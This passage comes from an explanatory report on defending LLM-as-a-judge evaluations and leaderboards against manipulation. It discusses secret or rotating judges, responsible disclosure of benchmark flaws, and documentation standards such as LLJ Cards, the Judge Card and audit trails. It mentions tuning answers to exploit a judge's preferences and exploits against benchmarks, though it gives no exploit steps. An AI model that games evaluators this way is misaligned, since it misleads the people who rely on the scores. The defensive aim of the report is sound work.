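Other weaknesses are more specific to one model. Weng and colleagues compared the cases in which rewording the policy changed each judge's verdict. For every pair of judges, fewer than a fifth of the cases that changed at least one verdict changed both. A secret judge is therefore probably safer from attacks on its quirks than from attacks on common preferences, such as for longer answers.

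*Fostering Coopetition While Plugging Leaks* (Lin, Campos and colleagues, 2022) points out that even leaderboard scores leak information about the hidden test set with every submission. It compares evaluations like TREC's to games in which all the players move at once, and leaderboards to games in which players take turns and everyone immediately sees each move.

### Choices between full release and secrecy

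An evaluator could make a leaderboard more like TREC by running it in rounds. The evaluator would keep the judge's prompt secret while submissions were open, then publish it with the answers and verdicts once the round closed. Outsiders could then check the scores, but nobody could use the details to improve an entry in that round. The next round would need new questions and preferably a new judge, because developers could use the published material to prepare.

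Rotating private judges would reduce the benefit of tuning answers to any one of them. Suppose a developer's tuned answers gain two points with one of four judges and nothing with the other three. If the evaluator picks a judge at random, the average gain is half a point. The protection is weaker if the judges share the preference the developer is exploiting.

Rotating judges also makes scores harder to compare over time. Changing an evaluation can change a model's score even if the model stays the same, as happened with Muse Spark 1.2. An evaluator can avoid this by rescoring old answers with each new judge, but that costs more.

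A researcher who finds a flaw in a judge or benchmark can also tell its maintainers privately before publishing, as the RobustJudge team did with Alibaba. Security researchers have long done this with software flaws, often setting a deadline so that maintainers can't ignore the report indefinitely. Private notice works best when one organisation can fix the problem, for example by deleting answers left in a test environment. It works less well for a bias that many models share, because no single maintainer can fix it and every evaluator who uses those models needs to know.

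Delaying publication helps only if someone uses the time to fix the flaw, and some fixes are slow. Several of the benchmarks that BenchJack attacked needed a redesign, so a short delay would have ended before they were safe. Researchers could instead publish how common and how serious a flaw is, and hold back the working exploit until the maintainers have fixed the flaw. Evaluators would then know not to rely on the affected scores, and anyone who wanted to cheat would still have to build the exploit.

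### Records that should accompany a score

Evaluators need to show how they produced a score, whatever they decide about flaws. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) propose 45 questions for anyone who uses an automated judge ("LLJ" is short for "LLM as a judge"). They group the questions into five cards, which cover the context, the criteria, prototyping, the final pipeline and the evaluation of the judge. Many of the questions, such as whose values the criteria reflect, are about good measurement in general.

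The prototyping card is the most useful one against manipulation. Evaluators use it to list the models, prompts and settings they tried and, if possible, the results of each. They also record whether they changed the criteria after testing and how they decided to stop. Honest answers would expose an evaluator who had tried ten judges and kept the one that most favoured a particular system.

The Judge Card proposed by Weng and colleagues is narrower and covers how far a safety judge's verdicts depend on the wording of its policy. The evaluator first runs the judge several times with the same policy to see how often its verdicts change by chance. The evaluator then tests reworded policies with the same meaning, followed by a strict and a lenient version. In the study, three people had to agree that a rewording kept the original meaning.

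In tests of four low-cost judges, just moving the exceptions to the start of the policy flipped up to 9.1 percentage points more verdicts than chance variation did. Replacing the strict policy with the lenient one flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe", as it should.

The card also includes a summary, the Policy Invariance Score:

PIS = 1 − 5 × (0.4Δ + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.3U), with a minimum of 0

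Δ is the share of verdicts that flip because of rewording, beyond chance variation (negative values count as zero). R is the share of flips between the strict and lenient policies that go in the expected direction. U is the share of flips that the researchers call unreasonable, because they occur in clear cases when the policy's meaning has not changed. For DeepSeek-V3.2, Δ was 0.035, R was 1 and U was 0.43, so the score was

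1 − 5 × (0.014 + 0 + 0.129) ≈ 0.28

The separate figures are more informative than this summary. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger judge, showed no extra flips from rewording but scored only 0.54, because 31% of its flips counted as unreasonable. Three of the five kinds of rewriting in the study kept the policy's meaning, so if half of the cases were clear, as in the study's main sample, about 30% of randomly scattered flips would count as unreasonable. The score may therefore penalise a judge for random variation.

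A Judge Card also applies only to the policy tested. Of the four low-cost judges, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under one policy and the most sensitive under another.

Ganhotra is more concerned with the benchmark than with the judge. His rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail", is a response to flawed coding benchmarks, which are usually graded with fixed tests. The trail would record how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, and which requirements the tests check but the tasks don't mention. It would also include the precautions against leakage, where a model has seen the test material in training, and how much uncertainty remains.

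He wants companies to follow the same rule for their private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, for example, it reported a score of 73.1% on an internal coding benchmark but disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contained or how anyone had checked it.

Evaluators should also publish the mixture of questions they use. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduces BenchHub, a tool for building custom test sets from 54 existing benchmarks. The researchers compared 15 open models on English questions, and 29.5% of model pairs changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. BenchHub is meant to help people match a test to its intended use, but someone could also choose a mixture that favours a particular model. Evaluators can guard against this by fixing the mixture and explaining their choice before they see any results.

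The table shows which records could expose particular kinds of manipulation.

| Manipulation | Record that could expose it | Proposed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Trying several judges and keeping the most favourable | Versions tried and their results | LLJ Cards |
| Changing the criteria to suit the results | Changes made after testing | LLJ Cards |
| Replacing the judge without saying so | Model version and date of use | LLJ Cards and Judge Card |
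| Choosing a policy wording that favours a system | Verdicts that flip under other wordings | Judge Card |
| Leaving out inconvenient responses as unreadable | Number of unreadable responses and their possible effect | Judge Card |
| Removing tasks that a favoured model fails | Tasks removed, and scores with and without them | Audit trail |
| Training a model on the test answers | Leakage checks | Audit trail |

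The way a study counts unreadable responses can change its results a great deal. Gemini 3 Flash often returned responses that the software couldn't interpret. When Weng and colleagues left these out, rewording flipped 7.6% of verdicts beyond chance variation. When they counted every unreadable response to a reworded policy as a flip, the figure was 26.6%.

All three standards depend on the evaluator's honesty. An evaluator who hid nine of ten attempts could still fill in every field. Registering a plan before testing or having an outside organisation keep the logs would make hiding attempts harder.

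The standards also conflict with secrecy. Chehbouni and colleagues expect evaluators to publish their final prompts, and a complete Judge Card identifies the test cases. An evaluator who wants to protect a judge still in use could give an independent auditor the full record immediately and publish it when the round closes.

Official rules also address how evaluations are documented. In its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), the US standards institute NIST advises organisations to document their test sets, metrics and testing tools, but the framework is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to document how they evaluated their models, including the criteria, metrics and results, and to give regulators this documentation on request. They don't have to publish all of it, so the arrangement is closer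 to a confidential audit than to a public card. The requirement applies to model developers, so it doesn't cover an independent organisation that only runs a leaderboard.
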